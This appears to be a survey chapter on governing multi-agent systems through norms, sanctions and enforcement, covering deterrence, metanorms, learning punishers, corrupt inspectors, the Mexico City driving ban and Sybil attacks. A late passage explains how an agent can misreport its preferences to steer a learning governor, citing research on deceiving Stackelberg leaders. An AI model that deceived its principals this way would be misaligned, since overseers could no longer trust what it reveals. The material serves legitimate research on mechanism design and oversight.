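Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007), in *Normative System Games*, treat compliance as a choice that each agent makes in its own interest. In their example, two agents share a resource that only one can hold at a time. At each step, the holder either keeps it or passes it on. Each agent ranks its goals on a scale from 0 to 8, and its utility is the highest goal that the system guarantees. Three of the levels matter here:

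- At level 4, the agent always has some chance of getting the resource later.
- At level 6, it is certain to keep getting the resource back.
- At level 7, it is certain to get the resource and may then keep it.

Without a law, both agents are at level 4. A law that requires the holder to always pass on the resource raises both to level 6. But if only agent 1 obeys, agent 1 is back at level 4 and agent 2 reaches level 7. The table shows each agent's gain in levels compared with having no law, with agent 1's gain first.

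| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 violates |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 complies | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 violates | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Ågotnes and colleagues call a law a Nash implementation if universal compliance is a Nash equilibrium. This law is not one, because an agent whose partner complies gets 3 by violating and only 2 by complying. The other three combinations of choices are equilibria, because an agent whose partner violates gets 0 either way.

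The result depends on the wording of level 7. The paper's formula also requires that the agent could hold the resource without interruption from the start, which is impossible if the other agent starts with it. Under that strict reading, a lone violator reaches only level 6, the same level it reaches when all agents comply, so the law is stable after all.

A stable law can also be a bad one. Suppose the law instead makes the holder keep the resource forever. An agent that alone breaks this law gives the resource away and never gets it back, so neither agent gains by breaking it, and the law is stable. But it lowers both agents from level 4 to level 0, because an agent that starts without the resource can never get it.

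A designer can easily check whether a given law is stable by comparing each agent's utility when everyone complies with its utility when it alone does not. Finding a stable law is harder, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete even with two agents. Deciding whether any law would make every agent better off is NP-complete even with one agent. Deciding whether a given law is Pareto efficient, which here means that no other law would be better for every agent, is co-NP-complete. A better law is easy to recognise once found, but no known method can quickly rule out that one exists.

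### Choosing norms and sanctions together

A governor can attach sanctions to a law that agents would otherwise break, instead of looking for one they already want to obey. In the market where each firm makes 27 or 36 units, suppose a norm forbids making 36. Violating the norm gains a firm 162 if its rival complies and 81 if its rival violates, so without a sanction both firms violate it. With a fine of 200, each firm does best to comply whatever its rival does. With a fine of 100, a firm does best to violate if its rival complies and to comply if its rival violates, so in equilibrium one firm complies while the other violates and pays the fine. These results assume that the governor catches every violation.

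*Norm-based mechanism design* (Bulling and Dastani, 2016) turns this kind of calculation into a general form of mechanism design. The governor chooses norms and sanctions that produce the behaviour it wants in equilibrium. The agents' preferences are logical formulas about the whole course of events, such as "I eventually get the resource".

The method addresses whether a given set of norms and sanctions has the effect the designer expects on rational agents, and whether any set would have that effect.

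For Nash equilibria, these problems are at the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes with NP on its first level. Most computer scientists believe that each level contains harder problems than the one below. The difficulty comes from nested questions, because the designer has to find norms under which the agents have suitable strategies and then make sure that no agent has a better alternative. Bulling and Dastani also propose a programming language for building systems with such norms.

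*Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) distinguishes a designer's aim of creating an equilibrium with the desired behaviour from the aim of eliminating every equilibrium without it. In the example with a fine of 100, no equilibrium has both firms complying, so neither aim is met. The paper also gives each norm a cost, which the designer pays either once or every time the norm applies, and looks for the cheapest norms that work.

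### Electronic institutions

Electronic institutions implement such rules in working software. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes an electronic institution as a machine-readable specification of roles and norms, together with software that admits agents and applies sanctions. Each agent takes a role when it enters, and that role and the stage of the interaction determine what the agent may do.

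An auction house could combine both kinds of rule. Its software would admit an agent as a buyer and would accept its bids only while bidding is open. The software couldn't force the winner to pay, so payment would be a norm. If the winner didn't pay, the auction house could keep the agent's deposit or exclude the agent from future auctions. Bench-Capon observes in *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms* that, in practice, agent-based methods often rely heavily on software that prevents violations.

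Ghoroghi points out that sanctions in an electronic institution work only if agents value something the institution controls. Exclusion is a weak sanction when an agent's owner can register a new agent under another name.

### From fixed to adaptive norms

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, the designer computes a law once, before the system starts. They recognised that this fails if the designer doesn't know the agents in advance or if the agents change over time. Later researchers made both the rules and the agents' responses to them more flexible.

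Viana and colleagues work on agents that adapt how they treat norms. They describe three cars: the pink one considers only the punishment it would suffer, the yellow one considers only its own goals, and the red one complies first and then pursues whatever goals it still can. The paper describes ongoing work and reports no measurements. Each car has a fixed attitude, so the paper doesn't show how a car would learn when to break a rule.

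If the rules can change, the system needs further rules about who may change them and how. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016) formalises two kinds of limit on rule-makers. One determines when an act counts as a valid change, as when a parliamentary vote enacts a law. The other requires the content of lower-level rules to comply with higher-level ones. King's case studies include European rules on data retention, which must respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. If a rule does not comply, King's software can search for the smallest set of changes that would make it do so.

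### Proposals for AI agents

Language models have revived interest in this tradition, because companies now deploy agents that act for different owners and are hard to predict. Dignum and Dignum want such agents to represent norms and roles explicitly. A secretary may have to bring coffee to a meeting but not to the boss's home, and an AI assistant should likewise know which orders fall within its role and when to question one. Dignum and Dignum doubt that models will learn this from data alone, since violations are rare and varied and most of the data comes from Western societies. They suggest starting from a traditional agent with explicit goals and using a language model only for particular parts of a task, so that the agent can check the result. Their position paper doesn't test the idea.

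Ghoroghi's more specific proposal deals with buildings in which agents for owners, tenants and the electricity grid negotiate with one another. A "constitution" sets higher-order rules for all the agents, whoever built them, and these rules are harder to amend than ordinary ones. This constitution controls what many different agents may do once they are running, whereas Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses written principles to train a single model.

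A simulation of the building, the verifier, checks every command before it reaches the equipment. In a worked example, an office building has an ordinary limit of 26 degrees, which the tenants' agent may relax to 27 in return for payment. A constitutional ceiling of 28 degrees protects occupants who take no part in the bargaining. The steps are as follows:

1. The grid's agent asks the building to cut its electricity use by 120 kilowatts for two hours on a summer afternoon, and wants an answer within a minute.
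2. The building operator's agent offers 150 kilowatts, because it earns more for a larger cut, and plans to cool the building less.
3. The verifier predicts 27.5 degrees on the top floor, with a margin of error of one degree. The temperature could reach 28.5, so the verifier blocks the plan and returns its reasons.
4. The operator's agent offers 120 kilowatts and plans to cool the building beforehand. The prediction is now 26.9 degrees, or 27.9 with the margin, and the verifier accepts.

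The building's carbon limit is a norm instead. A single afternoon adds little carbon, and forecasts of the grid's emissions are less certain than those of room temperature. The institution therefore afterwards compares metered emissions with the limit and can exclude agents that keep exceeding it. Ghoroghi would block an action when its harm is immediate, falls on people who can't renegotiate, and can be checked quickly enough in advance.

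Because the verifier can be wrong, an operator may appeal to human auditors and receive compensation for a mistaken refusal. Ghoroghi presents this as a research agenda, with illustrative figures and no test in a real or simulated building. With a margin of 1.2 degrees, the verifier would also have blocked the second plan, whose predicted temperature was 1.1 degrees below the ceiling. Ghoroghi notes that such models commonly have margins larger than one degree, so a verifier that required certainty could block many harmless plans.

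## Who detects and punishes violations

In the previous section, a fine of 200 kept both firms at 27 units, but only because the governor caught every violation. A firm whose rival complies gains 162 by making 36 units instead. A governor who catches one violation in four would therefore have to charge 648. Catching violations also takes effort, which each agent would prefer to leave to others.

### The deterrence condition

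Suppose an agent gains g from a violation, the governor detects it with probability p, and the sanction then costs the agent F. An agent that cares only about its average result complies if

p · F ≥ g.

If a violation gains an agent 1 and the probability of detection is 0.25, the fine must be at least 4 to remove the expected profit. With a fine of 3, the expected penalty is only 0.75, so the agent still gains 0.25 on average by violating.

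Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace this analysis to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and say the economist Gary Becker revived it in 1968. Becker emphasised that a governor can save money by raising the fine and inspecting less. A fine of 40 with a 2.5% chance of detection deters as well as a fine of 4 with a 25% chance, and needs about a tenth of the inspections.

Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons not to go that far. People consider a huge fine for a small offence unfair, and those who dislike risk suffer more from a rare large fine than from a frequent small one. If every violation carries the maximum fine, a violator also has no reason to keep the violation small. Suppose the cap in the two-firm market is 27 and the expected fine for exceeding it is 150, however large the excess. A firm whose rival complies then makes 40.5 units, because its gain of 182.25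 exceeds the expected fine. If the expected fine is instead 13.5 for each unit above the cap, the firm makes only 33.75 units, even though its total expected fine is lower, at about 91.

A governor may not want to deter every violation. If the fine equals the harm divided by the detection probability, an agent violates only when it gains more than others lose, as when a driver speeds to hospital. For a harm of 2 and a detection probability of 0.25, that fine is 8.

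The governor can also get violators to report themselves. An agent that expects to lose 1 on average by staying silent will confess if the fine for confessing is 0.99. Deterrence hardly changes, and the governor no longer has to find and prove these violations.

### Wrongful fines and agents that fines do not reach

Inspectors make mistakes. Let p now be the probability of an inspection, m the probability that the inspector clears a violator, and w the probability that the inspector fines an agent that complied. A violator expects to pay p(1 − m)F, but an agent that complies expects to pay pwF. Only the difference deters, so the condition becomes

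p · (1 − m − w) · F ≥ g.

Wrongful fines therefore weaken deterrence as much as missed violations do. If both error rates are 10%, the fine in the example has to rise from 4 to 5, and if both are 50%, as when the inspector decides by tossing a coin, no fine is large enough.

The governor also fines some compliant agents by mistake. If 1,000 agents all comply, it inspects 250 and fines 25. Each agent therefore expects to lose 0.125 just by taking part, which Polinsky and Shavell note can discourage useful activity.

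A fine can't take more than the agent has. If a violation gains an agent 1 and the agent owns 3, it complies only if the detection probability is at least 1/3. Software agents usually own nothing, so the fine has to reach whoever deployed them. Polinsky and Shavell argue for charging the principal whatever the agent can't pay, because otherwise the two together escape part of the penalty. The governor can also punish a dangerous act instead of the damage it causes. If an act has a 5% chance of causing damage of 100, a governor who detects everything can charge 5 for each act or 100 for each accident, and more agents can afford the 5.

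Rewards are another option, and *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* counts them as enforcement alongside penalties. An agent without assets can still lose a bonus. In the example, the governor could promise 4 to every agent it doesn't catch, which deters as well as a fine of 4. But the governor then has to pay every agent that complies.

Some agents don't respond to fines of any size. The yellow car at the Brazilian crossroads is designed to violate every norm. A pricing program that learns only from sales figures won't react to a fine that reaches its owner's legal department months later, so the fine works only if the owner then changes the program. If the owner does nothing, the governor has to remove the agent, as when a state takes away a driving licence. Polinsky and Shavell point out that such an exclusion should last as long as the harm it prevents exceeds its cost,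 whatever the probability of detection.

### Enforcement without a central authority

Sometimes the victim is best placed to identify the violator. A buyer who receives faulty goods knows who sent them, but people who live along a polluted river may not know which factory to blame. Polinsky and Shavell use this difference to explain why contract law relies mainly on private lawsuits, while environmental law needs public inspectors. If the victim and the violator expect to deal with each other again, they may not even need a court.

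Suppose two agents meet repeatedly. In each round, each agent earns 2 if both comply and 1 if both violate. If only one violates, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. In a single round, each agent earns more by violating, whether or not the other complies.

Now suppose each agent complies until the other violates, and then violates forever. Let δ be the discount factor, so that a point in the next round is worth δ points today. An agent that always complies earns

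2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

An agent that violates earns 3 once and 1 in every later round, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. The factor δ can measure patience or the probability that another round follows. The threat is credible because an agent that expects its partner to violate from now on does best to violate too.

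When each of the two firms can make either 27 or 36 units, cheating raises a firm's profit by 162 once and lowers it by 162 in every later round, so δ must again be at least 1/2 for the cartel to hold. If a cheating firm can choose any quantity, the threshold rises to about 0.53. Firms that are patient enough can therefore maintain a cartel without a contract.

This kind of enforcement has three requirements:

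- **Repeated meetings.** If both agents know which round is the last, they will violate in it. Nothing then depends on their behaviour in the round before, so they violate there too, and so on back to the first round.
- **Visible actions.** If an agent notices a violation only after two rounds, δ must be at least 0.71. False alarms also do damage. If one round in 100 produces one, permanent retaliation ends compliance after about 100 rounds on average, even though nobody cheated.
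- **Recognisable identities.** A violator that can return under a new name has no reason to fear retaliation.

Even when all of these hold, repetition doesn't guarantee compliance. Two agents that violate in every round are also in equilibrium.

### Why agents leave punishment to others

In a group of 20, an agent that retaliates by no longer complying harms 18 innocent agents along with the violator. Punishing only the violator would be better, but the punisher loses something by doing it. Suppose a violation lowers the payoff of each of the other 19 agents by 1, and punishing the violator lowers the punisher's payoff by 2. If the punishment prevents one future violation, the group avoids a loss of 19, but the punisher gives up 2 to avoid a loss of 1. Each agent therefore prefers to let another do the punishing, which economists call second-order free-riding.

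The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), simulated this problem with 20 players. Each player has two traits, which range from 0 to 1 in steps of one seventh. One generation runs as follows:

1. Each player gets four opportunities to violate. Each opportunity comes with a random probability of being seen, and the player violates if this is lower than its boldness.
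2. A violation earns the violator 3 and costs every other player 1.
3. A player that sees the violation punishes it with a probability equal to its vengefulness. This costs the punisher 2 and the violator 9.
4. Players with high scores leave two copies in the next generation, average players leave one, and players with low scores leave none. Small random changes keep new strategies appearing.

Axelrod ran this simulation five times, for 100 generations each. In one run, boldness was almost zero and vengefulness moderate. In two runs both were low, and in the other two boldness was high and vengefulness almost zero. These were stages of a single process. At first violators lose more from punishment than they gain, so boldness falls. Agents gain nothing by punishing, so vengefulness falls next. Once hardly anyone punishes, boldness rises again and stays high.

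Axelrod then added a metanorm, which requires players to punish anyone who sees a violation and does nothing. In 1982, for example, the United States imposed sanctions on foreign companies that defied its ban on supplying parts for a Soviet gas pipeline. In the simulation, a player caught ignoring a violation loses 9 points, and whoever punishes that player loses 2. All five runs now ended with high vengefulness and little boldness.

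Metanorms can protect terrible norms just as well as good ones. In Axelrod's first example, from Texas in 1930, a lynch mob burned down a courthouse to kill a prisoner. When one bystander called the fire a shame, another knocked him down with a bottle.

The simulation also assumes that a single trait governs how readily a player punishes violators and how readily it punishes those who ignore violations. Without this link, a player could improve its score by punishing only the violators, and players would have no incentive to punish those who ignore violations. Axelrod guessed that people's anger at violators and their anger at those who tolerate violations go together, but he called the role of metanorms speculative.

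### A longer run of the same simulation

In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt both of Axelrod's models and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations, which was not feasible in 1986. The norm almost always collapsed without the metanorm, as Axelrod had concluded. With the metanorm, the norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations but usually collapsed in the long run.

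| Version of the metanorms game | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Axelrod's settings | Usually collapsed in the long run |
| Random changes a tenth as frequent | Collapsed sooner, and recovered less often |
| Cost and penalty of punishing non-punishers cut to a tenth | Collapsed quickly |
| Gain from a violation raised from 3 to 10 | Survived in almost all runs |

In the last row, a larger temptation makes the norm easier to keep because a player who sees a violation and ignores it is as likely to be seen as the violator was. When everyone always punishes, violating is worthwhile only if the probability of being seen is below about 2.4%. The few remaining violations are so well hidden that a player who ignores one is also unlikely to get caught. Punishing is then no longer worthwhile, so vengefulness declines and boldness eventually returns. With a gain of 10, players take bigger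 risks, so those who fail to punish get caught more often.

Galan and Izquierdo also consider the original penalties extreme. A player can gain 3 from violating in a round but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. People may grumble at a colleague who arrives late, but they rarely grumble as much at coworkers who don't complain about it. The metanorm simulation therefore shows that mutual policing can work for a while under heavy penalties, but it gives little reason to expect such policing to last.

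### Learning agents that punish

In Axelrod's model, strategies spread by copying, and the players don't have to learn how to recognise or punish a violation. Two later experiments used reinforcement learning, so the agents had to learn both from experience.

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained populations of 12 agents, eight of which played at a time, in a simulated field with 24 kinds of berries. Each berry earns 4 points. One kind is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, every berry earns that agent only 1 point. An agent can also fire a beam at another, in which case the shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35.

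The researchers compared three versions of the game. The first has no rules. In the second, an agent that eats the poisonous berry appears to the others in a different colour. Whoever hits it with the beam takes 35 points from it, for a net gain of 15. The third version adds a "silly rule" that treats one harmless berry the same way.

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. They avoided it better with both the useful rule and the silly rule than with the useful rule alone. Adding the silly rule also raised the group's total score in the middle of training, although every correct punishment lowers that score by 20. The increase was statistically significant in two of ten stages after correction for multiple comparisons, and it did not last to the end of training.

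Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit to practice, since forbidding two berries leads to more violations early on and gives agents more chances to learn whom to punish. Some populations with only the useful rule later went back to punishing innocent agents, while those with both rules did not.

However, the game leaves out the hardest parts of enforcement. It marks every violator without error, and it rewards agents for punishing violators, so no agent has a reason to leave the job to others.

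Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, did not specify in advance what counts as a violation. In one of their games, 16 agents plant and eat berries in three colours, and a colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. The agents do best if they all plant one colour, but half prefer red and half prefer green, and each would rather eat than plant.

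Every agent sees a public record of who punished whom and in what situation, and uses it to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent gets a bonus for punishing behaviour that the classifier predicts the group would punish, and a penalty twice as large for punishing any other behaviour.

Over 20 runs, the most common colour came to cover more than half the field on average, and the agents earned more in total than agents without the classifier, even after subtracting losses from punishment. They did not punish less often, so the improvement came from whom they punished. Agents with the classifier also earned more in total in ten runs of a second game, where they had to agree on which kind of pollution to clean up. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than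 those with the public record.

Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. They had happened to plant blue early on, and punishment then kept them planting it. A governor that lets norms develop this way can't count on getting the ones it wants.

The classifier also had to stop learning partway through training. When it kept learning, total earnings rose early and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the agents may have forgotten how to punish a behaviour once it had become rare. If so, this resembles the metanorms game, where enforcement also decayed after it had succeeded.

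Neither experiment solves second-order free-riding among agents with different owners. Vinitsky and colleagues built the bonus for punishing into every agent. A company that deploys its own agent would earn more by leaving the bonus out and letting its competitors' agents do the punishing.

A punishment can also be hard to interpret. In the berry-planting game, agents punish with the same beam they use to drive rivals away from food, so an agent that gets hit may not have broken any norm. *Punish and Voice* studies this problem with people who can contribute to a common fund. It compares punishment, messages and both together, and finds that punishment increases cooperation when a message states the norm. People may also learn from one another how to enforce norms. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines whether people who watch others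 punish some violations apply the same principle to new ones.

### The enforcer's own incentives

A governor can avoid second-order free-riding by paying specialists to enforce the rules, although the specialists have goals of their own. Axelrod considers informal norms best for the many small violations that take little effort to punish, and law best for rare, large ones that justify the expense of police and courts.

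Suppose an inspector catches an agent that owes a fine of 4. Any bribe below 4 leaves both better off than an honest report would. If they agree on 2, the expected cost of a violation falls from 1 to 0.5, and violating becomes profitable again. Polinsky and Shavell discuss three remedies.

The governor can punish corrupt inspectors, but it first has to catch them. It can also reward inspectors for each violation they report. With a reward of 4, no agent can afford a large enough bribe, but an inspector can now earn 4 by accusing an innocent agent, or demand money from the agent in return for not accusing it. Like wrongful fines, this weakens deterrence, because complying no longer protects an agent. The berry game in Köster and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem by charging the shooter 20 for hitting an innocent agent. A real governor can do the same only if it can reliably find out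 who was innocent.

The third remedy is to pay inspectors more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal would leave them worse off. The deterrence condition then applies to the inspector as the agent. If the usual bribe is 2 and each bribe carries a 10% risk of dismissal, the job has to be worth at least 20 more to the inspector than the best alternative.

An honest governor may still have a reason to stop inspecting. Suppose an inspection costs 0.4 and the governor keeps the fines of 4. If every agent complies, inspections only lose money, so the governor stops them and agents start to violate the rules. In equilibrium, the governor inspects 25% of the time and agents violate 10% of the time. At these rates, fines cover the cost of inspections on average, and agents do equally well by complying or violating. If the governor could commit to inspecting slightly more than 25% of the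 time, every agent would comply. This would cost about 0.1 per agent and bring in no fines, so a governor funded by fines has little reason to do it.

Enforcers may also punish some agents and spare others. A marketplace that earns 500 a month from a large seller and 5 from a small one loses a hundred times as much by excluding the large one for the same violation. Axelrod simulated a related imbalance with groups of 20 and 10 players, modelled on white and black people in the American South. A violation harmed only members of the other group, and only they could punish it. Punishment reduced the payoff of a member of the larger group by 3 instead of 9. When Axelrod added metanorms, under which players punished members of their own group for ignoring a violation, the larger group could restrain the smaller one more easily than the smaller could restrain the larger.

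A public record like the one in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiment would help expose such favouritism. It lists both the punishments and the times when an agent could have punished another but chose not to. Anyone could then compare how often an enforcer spares large sellers and small ones.

Other checks apply to those who write the rules. King argues that if institutions state their rules in formal logic, citizens and judges can apply the same reasoning and predict each other's conclusions. Citizens could then see whether a rule-maker had exceeded its powers. But this check doesn't reveal an inspector who sees a violation and ignores it. A second inspector could watch the first, but might also take bribes.

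A governor could instead plant violations, some of them by agents that offer a bribe. It would know the right response to each one, so it could test inspectors without relying on another inspector's judgement. If one in ten violations an inspector meets is planted, every bribe carries the 10% risk of dismissal in the example above. Planted violations would also keep inspectors alert when real ones have become rare, provided that inspectors can't tell the two apart.

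## How agents adapt to rules and evade them

A rule can stop working even if honest inspectors catch every violation, because agents can find a way around it. A governor usually designs a rule from records of what agents did before the rule existed. Once it is in force, agents may change their behavior in response, and the old records may no longer describe them.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas criticised his contemporaries for using models estimated from past data to predict the effects of new policies. He argued that the numbers in these models summarise people's decision rules, which depend on what people expect and therefore on the policy itself. A model can forecast next year well under the current policy and still fail to predict the effects of a different one.

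One of Lucas's examples is consumer spending, illustrated here with hypothetical numbers. Suppose people spend 90% of their perceived permanent income, which is a weighted average of this year's income (5%) and expected income in later years (95%). When their income rises by a dollar, they usually raise their forecast for later years by only 30 cents, because many raises don't last. They then spend 0.9 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3), or about 30 cents, of the extra dollar. A government that relied on this figure would be wrong about almost any tax cut it announced, because people would spend 90 cents of each dollar if they believed the cut was permanent but only 4.5 cents if they knew it would last one year.

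### When the governor learns too

A governor can keep updating its rules as the agents change, but the agents also keep adapting to the rules, so what each side learns about the other can become outdated. Suppose a city looks at last week's traffic counts and closes the busier of two side streets to through traffic. Drivers move to the other street, so the city closes that one the next week and reopens the first. This can go on forever, even if the counts are accurate, because drivers change routes after each closure.

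Oesterle warns that agents typically adapt to get around whatever keeps them from their goals. A new rule may first cause chaotic behaviour, and the agents may never settle. Even if they do settle, the governor has to wait for them, so it gets few useful observations. In Karten and colleagues' simulated economy, workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to a new tax schedule, so the planner had only about 47 chances in a run of 6,000 steps to see what a schedule did.

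Mathematical guarantees for this loop are limited. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) analyses a leader that adjusts its payments to several learning agents. The method converges to a stationary point, where small adjustments no longer help, but the paper shows that several such points can exist, and the leader may end up at a poor one. In *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026), the planner doesn't know how the agents learn and changes its incentives more slowly than they adapt. Standard convergence arguments don't directly cover that method.

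Even a governor that follows a fixed formula can cause instability if its information is old. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, models a population in which a share x of agents break a rule. Violators gain a, and punishment costs them C. The probability of punishment, p, depends on how many violators there were Δ time units ago:

x′(t) = x(t) · (1 − x(t)) · [a − C · p(x(t − Δ))].

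Violations spread while the expected punishment is smaller than the gain and decline when it is larger. They are in balance at the share x* where p = a/C. With no delay, the population returns to this balance after a small disturbance. With a delay, it does so only if Δ is below

Δc = π / [2 · C · x*(1 − x*) · p′(x*)],

where p′(x*) is how steeply the probability of punishment rises with the number of violators. Suppose a = 1, C = 2 and x* = 1/2, so that Δc = π/p′. If each additional percentage point of violators raises the probability of punishment by 2.5 points, the governor can tolerate a delay of about 1.26 time units. If it raises the probability by 5 points, the limit is 0.63. A governor that cracks down more sharply therefore needs fresher information. Beyond the limit, violations rise and fall in cycles, because punishment peaks after most violators have already stopped and fades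 just as they return.

Itkin also simulated 240 agents on a network. Agents with fixed behaviour never produced large swings. Agents that reacted immediately to the current level of enforcement were stable without a delay, but 96% of their runs had large swings once the delay reached 8 steps. Among agents that learned from past punishments, 66% of runs had large swings at a delay of 20 steps. Itkin concludes that learning partly protects against delay. But learning also caused instability, since only about 42% of the learning agents' runs were stable with no delay.

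### Substitution and the Mexico City driving ban

Agents can obey a rule exactly and still defeat its purpose by switching to something it doesn't cover. The number plate rule on Pigou's roads, for example, admits even and odd plates to the narrow road on alternate days and gives an average trip of 45 minutes. A driver who has a car with each kind of plate can take the narrow road every day. If a fifth of drivers do this, 60% of all drivers use the narrow road on any given day. Drivers with two cars then need 36 minutes, and everyone else averages 48.

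Mexico City introduced a similar rule in 1989. Its programme, Hoy No Circula, bans most cars from the roads between 5 a.m. and 10 p.m. on one weekday each week, determined by the last digit of the plate. At first it covered 2.3 million vehicles, or 460,000 on each weekday. Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City*, applied a regression discontinuity design to hourly records from pollution monitoring stations, looking for a sudden change when the ban began that was distinct from the longer trend. If the ban had taken many cars off the road, pollution should have dropped at that date.

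Davis found no evidence that the ban reduced any pollutant. Pollution at weekends and late at night rose relative to weekdays, which is consistent with people moving trips to hours when the ban didn't apply. Davis estimated that the number of registered vehicles rose by about 21%. If the ban keeps a fifth of this larger fleet at home, 97% of the original number of cars can still drive (0.8 × 1.21). According to Resources' *Driving Restriction and Air Quality in Mexico City*, most of the added cars were used vehicles from other parts of the country, which tended to pollute more. Some people switched to taxis, which were among the dirtiest vehicles in the city. By a rough calculation, the ban cost vehicle owners over $300 million a year.

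The well-known second-car explanation has weaker support than the finding about air quality. Guerra and Reyes (2021), in *Who drives, where, and when?*, repeated the analysis of registrations and found a jump of about 18% across Mexico and about 20% in Aguascalientes, a state without a ban. The ban had started just as a long recession was ending and people everywhere were buying cars. Guerra and Reyes also cite a 2017 study that found only 1.2% of Mexico City's households had two cars that were both likely to be subject to the ban. That figure doesn't establish what people did in 1990, but it makes second cars an unlikely explanation for the ban's later failures.

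Drivers had easier ways to adapt, such as rescheduling trips or buying a newer car that was exempt because it polluted less. Guerra and Reyes found that two thirds of the vehicles on the road between Monday and Saturday were exempt, and that wealthier people were more likely to drive them. Adaptation also took time. In *The Effect of Transport Policies on Car Use*, Gallego, Montero and Salas (2012) used hourly readings of carbon monoxide, which comes mainly from exhaust. According to Guerra and Reyes's summary, the air improved at first but got worse within a year, so the ban would have looked successful to a governor who judged it after a month.

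In 2008 the city extended the ban to Saturdays. According to Quartz's *Cities are prohibiting cars to clean up the air*, this was supposed to cut pollution by around 15%, but a later study found little evidence of any improvement.

Driving bans work in some places. Of the 40 studies that Guerra and Reyes reviewed, 20 found less pollution or congestion, 9 found no effect or an increase, and 11 had mixed results. Many of the favourable studies are from Beijing, where people must win a lottery to buy a car, so a second car is hard to get.

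### False identities

A limit on each account works only if owners can't open more accounts. Suppose a platform caps each registered firm in the two-firm market at 27 units, and firm 1 registers twice. It may then make up to 54 units. If firm 2 still makes 27, firm 1's most profitable output is 40.5 units, which raises its profit from 1,458 to 1,640. If firm 2 also registers twice, each firm returns to making 36 units for a profit of 1,296, as if there were no cap.

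In a Sybil attack, one owner opens false accounts to get a larger share of a shared resource. Fernandez (2026), in *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems*, analyses this attack on a platform that can't carry out every request its agents make. If the platform gives each account an equal share regardless of who owns it, an owner with m of the N accounts gets m/N of the capacity. In a simulation with three owners, where a fair share was one third, one owner ran eight false accounts alongside four honest ones and got two thirds. With 16 false accounts, it got 80%. When the platform set a limit for each owner instead, the share stayed at one third however many accounts the owner opened. These results follow directly from the formula, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test how real owners behave.

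Fernandez then states an impossibility theorem. No rule that ignores ownership can both keep owners' shares closer to equal than their numbers of accounts and be strategy-proof, which here means that splitting into more accounts never raises an owner's share. The proof shows only that such a rule can't guarantee equal shares, and it doesn't use strategy-proofness. A platform that served only its oldest account would be very unfair, but it would ignore ownership and give nobody a reason to open another account. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a trade-off between fairness and strategy-proofness.

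The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that fairness, efficiency and strategy-proofness can't all hold at once. But the paper never defines efficiency, and the claim is false if efficiency means, as it naturally could, that no slot stays empty while somebody could use it. Suppose a platform has 12 slots to give out and knows who its three owners are. They can use 2, 6 and 9 slots. The platform offers each owner four, and divides whatever an owner can't use equally among the others, so the owners get 2, 5 and 5. No slot is wasted, and nobody gains by exaggerating their needs or opening more accounts.

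Giving each owner an equal share depends on knowing who owns which agents. Fernandez assumes that the platform has a correct and stable list of owners, which somebody with false accounts tries to prevent. If one of three owners poses as three separate companies, the platform counts five owners and gives the impostor 60%. Equal shares per owner are also hard to defend when one owner's agents serve a thousand customers and another's serve one.

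### Misleading a governor that learns

An agent can also act in ways that mislead the governor about its goals. Suppose a single firm serves the market at a cost of 12 per unit, and a governor acting for the buyers doesn't know the cost. The governor watches the firm for one period, infers the cost from its output, and then requires enough output to bring the price down to that cost. A firm that maximises its profit makes (120 − cost)/2 units. If this firm does so while the governor is watching, it makes 54 units, the governor correctly infers a cost of 12, and the firm earns no profit from then on.

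If the firm makes only 27 units, the governor infers a cost of 66 and requires an output of 54, which is the monopoly output. The firm then earns 2,916 in every later period, after a one-time loss of 729 from the deception. The governor can't detect the deception by watching longer, because a firm whose cost really was 66 would behave the same way.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies this kind of imitation in games where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) proves that a follower can always efficiently compute the best false preferences to imitate. The leader then learns a strategy that serves the follower's true preferences at least as well as any other imitation would. *Learning to Lead* (2025) makes the related point that an agent that knows how the principal will use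 its reported preferences can effectively control the principal's action by misreporting them.

The firm here exploits a restriction, a minimum output, although Oesterle lists manipulation as a weakness of governing through rewards. The restriction is vulnerable because the governor bases it on the behaviour of the agent it will restrict. The governor could instead estimate the cost from similar firms elsewhere, but this would introduce errors when the firms differ. Manipulation is also less of a problem with thousands of small agents, such as drivers, because no single driver can noticeably change a city's traffic counts.

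### Leaving the system

Agents who can neither change a rule nor get around it may leave. Economists describe this limit with a participation constraint. Agent i takes part only if

rᵢ(a*) ≥ vᵢ,

where a* is the equilibrium under the governor's rules and vᵢ is the agent's outside option, the most it could get elsewhere. If taking part has a fixed cost, such as rent for a factory, the agent's utility has to cover that too.

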